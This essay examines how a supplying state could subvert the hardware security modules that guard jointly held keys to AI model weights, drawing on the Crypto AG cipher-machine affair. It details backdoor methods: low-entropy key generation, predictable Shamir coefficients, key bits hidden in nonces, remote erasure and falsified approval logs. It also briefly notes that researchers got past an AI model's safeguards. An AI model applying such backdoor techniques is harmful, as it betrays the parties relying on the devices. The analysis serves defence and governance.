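# Crypto AG and the risk of subverted cryptographic hardware in multinational key custody

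## Why states would share a key to AI weights, and what the hardware could do

In multinational key custody, several states jointly control a cryptographic key that none of them would trust another to hold alone. Several recent proposals would apply some form of divided control to advanced artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, which run into the trillions for the largest models. Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model. States that build a model together therefore want to ensure that no member can withdraw it from the others, and that no member can take it and use it alone. They would encrypt the weights and divide control of the key so that only an agreed number of members acting together can use it.

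A device must create, divide and guard this key, and companies in one or two member states would probably build the device. The state whose companies build it (the "supplying state") may be able to read or block what the device protects. Governments have been spied on this way before, when they bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that American and West German intelligence secretly owned. How far a state can rely on a partner's device depends on what the device does at each step and which steps others can check.

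### Who proposes divided control

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a detailed plan. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. The weights would be encrypted "and parts are distributed to each of the Founding Members", and decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of them. All founding members would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought says both measures are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took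 full control of the data centres once AGI existed.

Decrypting the weights would take six of the nine members, or two thirds. The United States would need five partners, while any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without it, and any four members could block decryption by refusing. The voting rules have a precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Such a voting rule holds only while the strongest member obeys it, and the encryption is supposed to make it hold even if that member stops.

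The plan says almost nothing about the hardware that would do this. Its entry on encryption begins "if technically feasible". A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, gives Shamir's secret sharing as an example of a way to divide the key or the weights. The plan doesn't specify which of the two members would hold parts of, and it names no device to hold the key, no maker, and no procedure for creating the key. The note describes itself as work in progress and probably wrong in its specifics. Another footnote acknowledges that the United States might not accept shared kill switches, and suggests that each founding member instead own a fraction of the project's AI chips, which it could destroy at any time.

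Other proposals divide control differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership of allies, notes that participating states may want the weights themselves, and draws a comparison with Eisenhower's idea of an international "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers encrypting weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. It also considers splitting a model between data centres so that one internationally monitored site performs a small but necessary part of every computation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) takes splitting further by having each participant process only a piece of the model and changing the pieces over time so that those from different moments do not fit together.

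*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking by more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who placed a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth among the most important projects in AI security. This dedicated device would protect weights against theft, but whether it would also protect partners from each other depends on who builds it.

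### The withdrawal of June 2026

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. They argue that mid-sized economies must either adopt foreign models, which the supplier can degrade or cut off, or do without and fall behind. They propose a joint project with guaranteed access for its members, an argument that Uppsala University (2026) repeats.

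On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners in cyber defence. Three days later it received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned only for American organisations that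 the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Other governments were alarmed by how easily the order cut off access, even though it was not aimed at allies and American customers lost the models too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the United States acted without published criteria and at first without exemptions for allies, and that the French president warned against building on models that someone could switch off overnight. They compare the case with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny the GPS signal in a crisis and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Although the June order was corrected within three weeks and may have been an aberration, they argue that governments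 tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works. Brookings also cites the order as evidence that the risk to middle powers is real.

The order took effect because Anthropic ran the models itself and had to obey. States that held the weights and could decrypt and run them in their own data centres would have been much harder to cut off. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to store weights locally. But if decryption depends on a device whose maker must obey the same government, that government could give the maker a similar order.

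### Keys, randomness and the devices that hold them

Encryption scrambles a file using a key, which is a long number. The method is normally public, so only the key is secret. A modern key often has 256 bits (binary digits), which allows 2<sup>256</sup> values, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. An attacker who tried a billion values a second would need about 4 × 10<sup>60</sup> years to try them all.

That figure assumes that every value is equally likely. Keys come from a random number generator, the part of a device or program that produces unpredictable numbers, and entropy measures how unpredictable they are. If an attacker knows that a key is one of N equally likely values, the key has log<sub>2</sub> N bits of entropy for that attacker. A perfect 256-bit key has 256 bits of entropy, but one that an attacker can narrow down to a thousand candidates has only about ten, even though it looks just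 as random. Because entropy depends on what the attacker knows, a key can be weak against the firm that built the generator and strong against everyone else.

Organisations usually keep valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without revealing them. Its built-in software, called firmware, controls what it does. An HSM normally accepts new firmware only if it carries the maker's digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the maker can produce. This keeps thieves from loading software that would hand over the keys. But the maker, or a government that can compel the maker, can still sign firmware that subverts the device after a state has bought it.

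A threshold scheme divides a key among n holders so that any t of them can use it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Shamir's method for t = 3 uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. The device picks random numbers a and b, forms f(x) = K + ax + bx², where K is the key, and gives holder number i the value f(i). Any three holders can recover the curve and compute K as f(0). Two holders learn nothing about K, because for every possible K some parabola passes through both of their points. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Each share is as long as the secret, so one would divide a 32-byte key this way and not the weights themselves.

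The holders usually create an important key at a key ceremony, where witnesses check that the right people take part and that each step follows a script. The witnesses can see the cards, the screen and the printed log, but not what happens inside the chip.

### From a key's creation to its destruction

The HSM makes the key with its random number generator, typically a circuit that samples electrical noise and a program that turns the samples into evenly distributed bits. A maker who weakens either one can later guess the key. The owner is unlikely to notice, because a good program makes even predictable input look random to anyone who lacks the maker's secret.

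The device next divides the key, and this step has a weakness that is easy to overlook. The states might distrust the generator and supply their own random numbers for K, but let the device choose a and b. If the maker can predict a and b, it can compute the key from a single share, since K = f(i) − ai − bi². The supplying state, which holds a share like every other member, could then recover the key alone, even though the scheme is meant to require three of the five shares. More crudely, the device could keep a copy of the key when it hands out the shares.

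An HSM erases the key it stores if it detects tampering, as owners want. But anyone who can trigger this erasure remotely can destroy the key, and a maker can add a remote trigger with a signed update.

The key is most exposed when it is used. Three members present their shares, usually on smart cards, and the HSM rebuilds the key and either decrypts the weights or passes the key to the machines that will run the model. The whole key is then briefly in one device, regardless of the treaty's terms. A rigged device can leak it through ordinary traffic. Common encryption methods attach to each message a 96-bit value, often random, that anyone can read. The device could fill this value with bits of the key, encrypted with a secret its maker holds, and three messages would carry all 256 bits. In threshold schemes, each member's own device performs part of the decryption and the key is never rebuilt,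 but this helps less if the same firm made all the devices. The chips that run the model must also work on readable weights, so members who depend on foreign chips must trust the chips' maker too.

Owners back up their keys because HSMs fail. The HSM exports the key in encrypted form, and often only another device of the same make can restore it. A maker that has kept a way to decrypt these backups can read any it obtains. An owner who comes to distrust the maker may also be unable to restore the backups on another maker's hardware.

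If members erase every copy of the key and every share, all encrypted copies of the weights become unreadable. But a device that has hidden a key can show the same message as one that has erased it. Erasure also does nothing about weights that someone has already decrypted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that anyone who possesses the weights can run and modify the model without its developer, and once weights are public, nobody can recall them.

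### Reading, disabling and misreporting

If the state that supplies the hardware can read the key, it can get the weights without asking its partners. The partners may never find out, and if they do, changing the key will not remove the copy that state already has.

Victims notice a disabled device at once, unlike a leaked key, and they may recover if they have another way to decrypt. If a threshold scheme requires three of five members, the others can carry on when two refuse to cooperate, but the scheme gives no protection against a single firmware update that stops every device of one make. The obvious precaution is to keep spare devices and extra backups, but each of these is one more place from which somebody could read the key. A partnership has to decide whether it is more worried about losing access to the key or about somebody else reading it.

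The device can also misreport who approved an action. It could decrypt after one approval and record three, enter the wrong state's name in the log, or display one request and carry out another. This lets the supplying state use the model without authorization, even if it never learns the key, and a partner may be blamed. If each state signs its approvals on its own equipment, the partners can compare records and expose a false entry, but only after the action has taken place.

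Under Forethought's plan, a leaking American-made device would let the United States decrypt the weights alone, which should take six members. A device that the United States could disable would give it a veto over decryption, which it doesn't have under the two-thirds rule.

### A five-state key with 40 bits of entropy

Suppose five states hold shares of a 256-bit key, and any three can use it together. The device that made the key supplied only 40 bits of entropy. It could have done this by drawing a random 40-bit number and using a mixing function to combine it with a constant known only to the maker, producing the 256-bit key. The device then worked as specified, splitting the key into five valid shares, distributing them and erasing its own copy.

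The maker can find the key without a share, using some of the encrypted weights, which a state that hosts one of the project's data centres already has. It computes the key that each 40-bit number would have produced and tries it on those weights until the output makes sense. There are 2<sup>40</sup> such numbers, about 1.1 trillion. At a billion a second, trying them all takes about 18 minutes, and finding the right key takes half that on average.

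| Entropy against the maker | Candidate keys | Time to try all at a billion a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>60</sup> years |

Shamir's method still works here, since two shares alone reveal nothing about the key. The maker does not use the shares, so raising the threshold from three to five would not slow it down.

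The other four states could have detected this flaw if they had free use of the device and generated enough keys to find a repeat. A device with only 2<sup>40</sup> possible keys should produce its first duplicate after about 1.3 million of them, while a sound generator would never produce one in practice. Standard statistical tests would miss the flaw, because the mixing function makes the output look uniform. The maker could also prevent repeats by replacing the random 40-bit number with the device's serial number and a counter, which would leave the maker even fewer candidates to try. Testing the output cannot rule this out. That is one reason to generate the key jointly on devices from several makers, as in a research design called Myst, so that one uncompromised device is enough to keep the key unpredictable.

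## Crypto AG: secret ownership and who was spied on

According to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, more than 100 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company based in the Swiss canton of Zug. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned the company from 1970, and codebreakers in both countries read much of what the machines encrypted. Some customers were NATO allies of the United States and West Germany.

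Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to the American radio programme *Fresh Air*, Greg Miller of the *Washington Post* obtained a secret CIA history of the operation, and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a similar BND account. The *Post*, ZDF and Swiss television jointly reported the story in February 2020, but nobody has published the documents in full. The most detailed account of their contents is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch specialists who gave the journalists technical advice. The page, last changed in September 2025, still lists the CIA history as unreleased.

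The evidence is firmer for the beginning and end of the story. Declassified American papers collected by the National Security Archive (2020) cover the 1950s. The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) covers the years after 1993 and reports on an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's delegation for overseeing the intelligence services. The delegation had access to Swiss intelligence files and a copy of the CIA history, which it accepted as genuine despite some errors about Switzerland. But the terms of the purchase, most of the cover arrangements and the quarrels between the owners are known mainly from what the two services wrote about themselves and each other.

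### From a private understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War, when an American manufacturer built 140,000 of his M-209 cipher machines for the US Army. After the war most countries used Hagelin equipment, and American and British codebreakers could read the messages it encrypted. They might not be able to do the same with his next machine, the CX-52. In 1950 his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, drafted a deal under which Hagelin would receive $700,000, sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, and let the CIA control sales of the new model. Friedman's superiors did not trust Hagelin and rejected the deal. Hagelin acted as if they had accepted it, passing on details of his customers and, in 1952, sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

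According to the declassified papers, an American intelligence board authorised Friedman in 1955 to make Hagelin a new proposal, which Hagelin quickly accepted. Friedman's report of a 1957 visit describes a planned line of machines with different levels of security. "West-oriented countries" would get stronger encryption than friendly neutrals, possibly including Finland. A third group, of doubtful loyalty or leaning towards the Soviet Union, included Indonesia, India, Egypt and all of the Near East. The instruction booklets for each level would carry secret marks so insiders could tell them apart.

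The deal was unwritten, which made it hard to enforce. Unsold CX-52s were piling up, and in 1957 Hagelin quietly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list. In 1958 the CIA took over the negotiations from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. The CIA planned to buy the company for $2 million, but accountants valued it at less and NSA withdrew its support.

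On 10 November 1960 the CIA signed a licensing agreement with Hagelin. He kept his company and could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart set out what he could sell to other countries. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. In the mid-1960s NSA began to design the inner logic of new machines. Until then the Americans had mostly kept strong machines away from certain countries, but NSA's designs let them supply weak machines that looked strong.

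A rival offer led to the purchase. In January 1967 a French cipher official told Hagelin that France and West Germany wanted to buy Crypto AG together. Hagelin, who was 74, told the CIA. After more than two years, the Americans agreed to buy the company in equal partnership with the BND and shut the French out. Hagelin sold on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum gives the price as about $7 million, half from each service, but at the 1970 exchange rate of roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar it was nearer $6 million. A memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA its half of the company.

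### How the owners hid

Hagelin had already made the ownership hard to trace, mainly to reduce his taxes. Crypto AG belonged to a Liechtenstein holding company owned through bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper certificates and need no register of names. A Liechtenstein law firm, Marxer and Goop, provided a nominal owner and declined to discuss its clients' affairs.

The two services added layers to this structure, and each participant knew only the next one in the chain. On 1 June 1970 the West German federal asset administration, which the BND used for covert payments, transferred the money to Deutsche Treuhand, a trust company in Munich. The next day Deutsche Treuhand contracted to buy Hagelin's rights in the holding company. The law firm's nominal owner then issued a transfer document with the new owner's name left blank. Deutsche Treuhand passed the document to the asset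 administration, which gave it to the BND, and the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA.

| Participant | Role | Whom it took to be the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marxer and Goop | Provided the nominal owner | Deutsche Treuhand |
| Deutsche Treuhand | Bought Hagelin's rights as trustee | The federal asset administration |
| Motorola's chief executive | His company built NSA's algorithms into new machines | Siemens |
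| French and Swedish intelligence | Heard about the sale from the new owners | Siemens, as the owners intended |

Siemens nearly became a real owner of Crypto AG when the BND could not find its half of the price and asked the company to pay. Siemens backed out in December 1969, and the chancellor's intelligence coordinator raised the money. Siemens did agree to act as cover by providing an advisory board, through which the German cipher office, the BND's codebreaking partner, could influence designs. The board also made it believable, if anyone asked, that Siemens owned the firm.

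The Americans worked through Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company that posed as a consultancy. NSA experts visited Zug under its name and advised the engineers on algorithms. Evidence beyond the leaked histories supports this account. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* obtained the minutes of an August 1975 meeting at Motorola. The minutes listed an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackebee, as a representative of Intercom. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed them as nonsense.

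The cover also withstood a police investigation. In 1994, after a former salesman publicly accused the company, the Swiss federal police questioned him and 20 other people, including current and former employees, directors and members of the Siemens advisory board. According to the GPDel, the police traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital behind it, and acknowledged in their final report of May 1995 that they had been unable to identify the true owners. Five years later, another chief executive of Crypto AG argued that no third party could possibly be involved because a Liechtenstein holding company owned the firm.

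A state that distrusts American devices might prefer to buy from a neutral country, as Crypto AG's customers appeared to be doing. Checking who owned the company would not have helped them much, since the Swiss police tried to find out and failed.

### Secure machines and readable ones

Crypto AG sold "secure" machines, whose encryption algorithms the NSA could not break, and "readable" machines, whose algorithms had a weakness that let the owners' codebreakers recover messages with enough computing power. The readable machines still kept out ordinary eavesdroppers.

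The partners agreed at first that all NATO countries, together with Sweden and Switzerland, could buy secure machines. NSA then removed Greece, Italy, Spain and Türkiye from this group, and eventually Portugal and even Belgium. Crypto Museum describes NSA's policy as selling readable equipment to everyone. The BND opposed selling it to allies and wanted to keep producing both secure and readable versions, but it lost the argument. By the late 1980s all six countries, each by then a NATO member, were on the list of targets that used Crypto AG equipment.

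South Korea was on the same list. A longer list of targets in the leaked documents includes Japan, Austria, Ireland and the United Nations. Japan and South Korea would be two of the nine founding members of the AI project that Forethought proposes. Another founding member, the Netherlands, helped the Americans spy on an ally.

That ally was Türkiye, and the machine was Aroflex, which the Dutch company Philips, not Crypto AG, made in the 1980s. Philips had developed this secure cipher machine with Siemens exclusively for NATO. NSA discovered that Türkiye planned to order more machines than it needed and use the surplus for its diplomatic messages, which the Americans had been reading. Türkiye rejected a weaker civilian version, and Siemens refused to make a special one. NSA, a Dutch intelligence service and Philips then produced a deliberately breakable machine that looked like a genuine Aroflex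 but was a modified civilian model. The Americans could still read Turkish diplomatic traffic, but the Germans no longer could.

These cases suggest that alliance membership is weak protection for a state that relies on a partner's device. NSA could remove a country from the secure list before its next delivery, and had good reason not to announce the change. A partner that received sound devices at the start of a joint AI project would have no assurance that their replacements were also sound.

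### What the owners kept from each other

The two services owned the company equally, but they had unequal resources and did not share everything they learned. NSA had an array of Cray supercomputers, while the German cipher office did not get its first Cray until 1985 and relied on clever programming before then. NSA sent the Germans copies of intercepted messages, and each side broke them separately. The CIA never found out how successful the Germans were.

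In November 1972 NSA refused to tell the German cipher office how to break the H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic machine, even though the Germans owned half of the company. They had also reviewed the design and hired Siemens to repair its technical faults after the Italian Army returned its first 82 units. NSA had designed the machine's logic in 1965, and Frank Raven, the NSA official concerned, would not discuss anything that predated the joint purchase of Crypto AG. The following spring he allowed informal discussion, provided that nobody wrote anything down.

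Another quarrel followed in 1973 because the Americans had told the British about the operation and were sharing its results with them without telling the Germans.

Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor who was the company's mathematician until 1995, thought that joint ownership had let each partner keep the other in check. When the CIA became the sole owner, he worried about what it would do with the two classes of machine. He was well placed to judge because he designed algorithms for both services, but the record only partly supports him. Owning half of the shares did not enable the Germans to protect their European allies or, at first, to get an explanation of the H-460. It did give them a part in designing later machines, and the importance of that role became clear once they gave up their shares.

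The German withdrawal from Crypto AG began in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, on suspicion of spying. He was held for about nine months, and his bail was $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House overruled it the next day, and the BND paid the whole sum. Bühler came home in January 1993, lost his job in March and went to the press. The BND already had other reasons to leave. The company was no longer making profits, the risk of exposure was growing, and the BND wanted, over the CIA's objections, to protect Germany's European partners from American espionage, including industrial espionage. The two agencies signed the terms of separation in December 1993. The CIA paid $17.1 million for the German half and became sole owner on 30 June 1994, remaining so until it sold off the business in 2018.

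The services disagree about what happened next. The terms entitled Germany to keep receiving intelligence from the operation, and the CIA says it honoured them. A BND officer, identified by Crypto Museum only as METAL, a code name, says the Americans began to "improve" some of the algorithms, after which Germany could no longer read messages encrypted with them and would have been blind without help from Swedish intelligence. The CIA could have passed on finished reports while it changed the algorithms, so the two accounts do not entirely conflict. Both come from unpublished documents by interested parties. If METAL is right, Germany lost its access because the remaining owner updated the product, and the maker of a hardware security module could do the same.

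### The others who could read the traffic

Germany also had partners whom the CIA had not chosen. From 1976 Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated in a secret alliance called Maximator. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), its members broke coded diplomatic messages together and exchanged the algorithms used in Crypto AG's weakened machines. France, which the Americans had kept out of the purchase, could therefore read messages encrypted on the machines. The alliance stayed secret until Bart Jacobs, a Dutch professor, described it in April 2020.

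The Falklands War of 1982 shows how knowledge of a weakness can spread, though accounts conflict. Nehring (2020), in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, writes that the BND and the CIA passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain. Crypto Museum, citing Jacobs, says that NSA refused to help and that the Dutch Navy instead shared its ability to read the Argentine machines, which let British codebreakers decrypt the messages themselves. The second account is more specific. If it is correct, a state that owned no part of Crypto AG helped Britain exploit its machines after one of the owners had refused.

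The Daily Beast quotes a boast from the CIA history that customers were paying for two foreign countries, and perhaps five or six, to read their secrets. The true number was probably higher than six. Crypto Museum names Britain, Denmark, France, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden as countries that gained some ability to read the traffic, which makes eight with the two owners.

Switzerland was a ninth, though it did not belong to Maximator. In the autumn of 1993, its foreign intelligence service learned who owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting weak devices. The service began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could break the devices too, and did not try to stop the exports. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it kept its access only because the Americans agreed. The GPDel classes this as cooperation between intelligence services and concludes that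 the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also considers that the Americans gained, because the operation was safer with a Swiss service that knew about it and benefited from it.

Only the head of the Swiss service and one or two others inside it knew that foreign intelligence was behind Crypto AG. While the federal police were trying to identify the company's owners, the service told them it had no indication of foreign intelligence involvement. It also withheld the truth from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, in a note of March 1994. The service and its successor told no later defence minister about the matter until August 2019. In 2017, the successor agency's director had refused to accept a written note on the subject.

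Villiger may have learned the truth in another way. According to the CIA history, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board told Villiger who owned the company, and other files confirm that the company's managers believed this conversation took place. Villiger told the inquiry that he had probably discussed the company with the board member but did not remember hearing about its ownership. The board member denied that he had known who owned the company. The GPDel could not establish what was said.

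The Swiss government's reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (Bundesrat, 2021), agreed that the service should have informed its overseers, and it blamed staff who had meant to keep the operation beyond political control. The reply also gives official support to the central claim of the leaked histories. It reports that federal prosecutors, who had by then closed a criminal case over the company's exports, took it as given that exported machines had contained weaknesses that let informed intelligence services break the encryption. The prosecutors also took it as given that Swiss use of those weaknesses was part of cooperation with foreign services.

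Partners in a shared AI project might want a neutral state to make or inspect the device that holds the key. Switzerland had that role for Crypto AG's customers. When Swiss intelligence discovered the weakness in the company's machines, the service had more to gain from using it than from warning the customers.

### The CIA's case and the criticisms

The CIA history calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". In 1977 NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29% or less. By about 1980 it could read 96% of intercepted traffic from the electronic machines that the two services had influenced, but only 7% of the traffic from new machines by Gretag, a Swiss competitor they did not control. The agencies were reporting on their own success, but exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the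 gap between the two makers.

Iran was the most valuable source of intelligence. In 1988, NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80% to 90% of the country's total traffic. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, it learned from decrypted messages that Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. The operation also paid for itself for many years because the owners sold the machines at a profit, and the BND used its share to finance other operations.

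Nehring writes that the CIA and the BND knew of torture, massacres and planned coups by South American dictatorships, and that it is unclear whether they ever told their own governments. The company's employees ran risks they did not know about, and Iran imprisoned Bühler over a secret that nobody had told him. The Green politician Balthasar Glättli called the Swiss authorities' conduct "banana republic behaviour", as Swissinfo reported, and demanded consequences for those responsible.

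The Bundesrat found that hardly any other state had reacted to the reports, and that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's foreign policy or credibility. Some governments may have complained privately to Washington or Berlin, but the muted response gives a supplying state little reason to expect that exposure would do it much harm.

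## Crypto AG: how the machines were weakened and why customers kept buying

Crypto AG's customers could open, test and compare their machines, so the company's owners needed weaknesses that their own codebreakers could use but a customer's specialists would miss. With one known exception, the machines used algorithms that American or German codebreakers had weakened. The codebreakers still had to work out each key, sometimes with large computers. In 1998 the American journalist Wayne Madsen wrote that the machines sent the secret key along with each message. Crypto Museum thinks he was right about most of the affair but wrong about this. It knows of only one device that worked that way, the CSE-280 voice encryptor.

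A weakened algorithm is harder to detect than a machine that transmits its key, because it adds no extra information to the traffic. The machine does what its design specifies, and two machines with the same key exchange messages without error. The owner can find the flaw only by working out how to break the cipher, which takes mathematicians that many customers did not have.

### Manuals and a predictable cycle

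The earliest method changed the instructions and left the machine unaltered. The CX-52, a mechanical machine that had worried American codebreakers in the 1950s, had six wheels with small pins around the rim, which the user could push in or out. For each letter of a message, the pins determined how far the machine shifted that letter through the alphabet and how far each wheel then turned. A recipient with the same settings could reproduce the shifts and undo them. In the strongest version, the wheels had 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions, which gives about 2.8 billion combinations.

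Because the pins also controlled the wheels' movement, a poor choice of settings could put the machine into a short loop of positions, making it repeat the same shifts. This is a serious fault in any cipher of this type because a codebreaker can subtract one encrypted stretch of text from another that used the same shifts. The shifts cancel, leaving the difference between two pieces of ordinary language. The codebreaker then guesses a word in one piece and checks whether something sensible appears in the other.

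Users could easily pick such settings without knowing it, and Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* gives this as the reason why neither the US Army nor NATO adopted the machine. A good manual would have told users which settings to avoid. In 1963 NSA and the CIA agreed to have the manuals rewritten so that different customers would understand secure operation differently. Two customers could therefore own identical machines and get very different protection from them. The French Gendarmerie bought a batch of CX-52s that year, and its manual has more advice on proper use than the one other customers received, though Crypto Museum is cautious about calling any particular manual rigged.

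A customer with a competent cipher office could still choose good settings whatever the manual advised. In 1965 Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, got around this by modifying the CX-52 so that it always ran through a long cycle. This fixed the known problem of short cycles, but the wheels now moved in a pattern that looked random and that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the modified machine, the CX-52M, as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers. Hagelin knew about the weakness and did not disclose it. Anyone who tested the CX-52M for short cycles would have found it better than the old model, although Crypto Museum judges it to have been weaker.

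Brazil gave up machines whose cipher no amount of computing could break if users followed the rules. The machines, a version of the CX-52, took their shifts from a punched paper tape of random characters that was as long as the message and used only once. When Hagelin learned in 1960 that NSA did not want these machines in Latin America, he persuaded Brazil to swap them for a model NSA could read.

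### Ciphers built from shift registers

By the mid-1960s electronics were replacing wheels, and Jenks applied the same idea to the shift register, a circuit with a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, every bit moves one place along, the bit at the end becomes the output, and the circuit fills the empty cell at the other end with the sum of the bits in chosen cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

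A register of four cells can generate a sequence in which each new bit is the sum, modulo 2, of the bits three and four places before it. Starting from 1000, it produces 100010011010111 and repeats after 15 steps, or 2<sup>4</sup> − 1, the longest cycle possible with four cells. A well-chosen register of 64 cells would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps to repeat. The sender's machine adds this output to the bits of the message. The recipient's machine starts from the same register contents, which serve as the key, and adds the same output again to recover the message.

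The output has nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones and passes simple statistical tests, but each bit is a sum of earlier bits. Anyone who obtains eight consecutive bits from the four-cell register can solve for its rule and contents and predict everything that follows. In general, 2n consecutive bits are enough to do this for a register with n cells. Designers therefore combine several registers or pass their output through a more complicated function, and the cipher's strength depends on how they do this. If the designers understand the mathematics much better than the customer, they can choose a method that they can break but the customer cannot.

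Jenks designed such a cipher for the H-460, the company's first electronic machine. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, the cipher's output looked random to outsiders but was more or less predictable to NSA. Exactly how the weakness worked is still not public, and the museum is looking for someone who can describe it in detail.

Italy and Egypt, as well as NSA, knew of this weakness by 1976. Cuba could probably read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and in 1988 it gave its analysis and decryption software to the Stasi, East Germany's security service. By then the H-460 was an old model, but any customer still using it was exposed to the Soviet bloc as well as to the West.

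### A key in the opening signal

The CSE-280, released in 1971, was a military radio with a digital voice encryptor attached. Users set an eight-digit key on thumbwheels and could set a second key inside the case. Together, the two keys gave 10<sup>32</sup> possibilities, far too many to search.

The CSE-280 encryptor started each transmission with a new sequence of bits to synchronize the receiver, and it hid the key in that sequence. Because the sequence was necessary and had to change every time, a few more random-looking bits would attract no attention. An eavesdropper who knew how to extract the key did not need to search for it. The German cipher office had designed the encryption, and Crypto Museum's *CSE-280* says that the NSA became able to read it after the joint purchase of the company.

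Syria's army used the CSE-280 and somehow learned that its encryption was weak. It complained to Crypto AG, where Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, supplied a stronger algorithm. In late 1976 NSA discovered that it could no longer read Syrian traffic.

### Repairs that kept the machines readable

Usually the owners controlled the repair. When Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460 in 1976, the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, calmed them and had the machines sent back to the factory. NSA's Dave Frasier had designed a stronger algorithm, and in 1977 the company fitted a different variant of it for each country. Workers had wired the variants by hand on circuit boards, in a tangle that was hard to trace. Customers had good reason to like this arrangement, because a neighbour with the same model could not read their messages. NSA could still read all of them, with more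 effort. Because each variant was private, no other customer would be studying the same algorithm and might warn of a flaw.

The HC-500 series replaced the H-460 in the same year. Jenks also designed its algorithm, which ran as software on an ordinary Motorola microprocessor, and he intended it to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, less than two years after the launch, a Crypto AG engineer named Jürg Spörndli found that he could break it with 100 characters of known text. Spörndli did not know who owned the company. Crypto Museum thinks he had probably attended a seminar by Martin Hellman, an American who had helped make cryptography a subject of open academic research.

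An attacker can often find or guess part of a message, because official messages tend to begin with the same headings and forms of address, and governments sometimes publish documents they have also sent in code. Subtracting the known text from the encrypted version leaves the cipher's output for that stretch. If 100 characters of output are enough to recover the key, the attacker can read everything else encrypted with it. Any competent foreign intelligence service, not only Crypto AG's owners, could have used this weakness, and the company had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines.

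Frasier designed another repair, which stopped this attack but still let NSA and the Germans read the encrypted messages, though with considerably more work. For the HC-520, a portable model popular in South America, the new algorithm came on three memory chips. A skilled technician had to remove the old chips from the processor board and solder in the new ones.

In June 1979 the Argentine Navy found the same weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military government was then murdering opponents by throwing them out of aircraft over the sea, and Wagner feared he would be next. He immediately offered the Argentines the NSA repair, and they accepted it. According to Crypto Museum, they really wanted to read their neighbours' messages, and they asked the company to promise not to tell those neighbours about the flaw. The weakness was more useful to Argentina if other customers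 did not know about it, which helps to explain why one government's discovery did not warn the rest.

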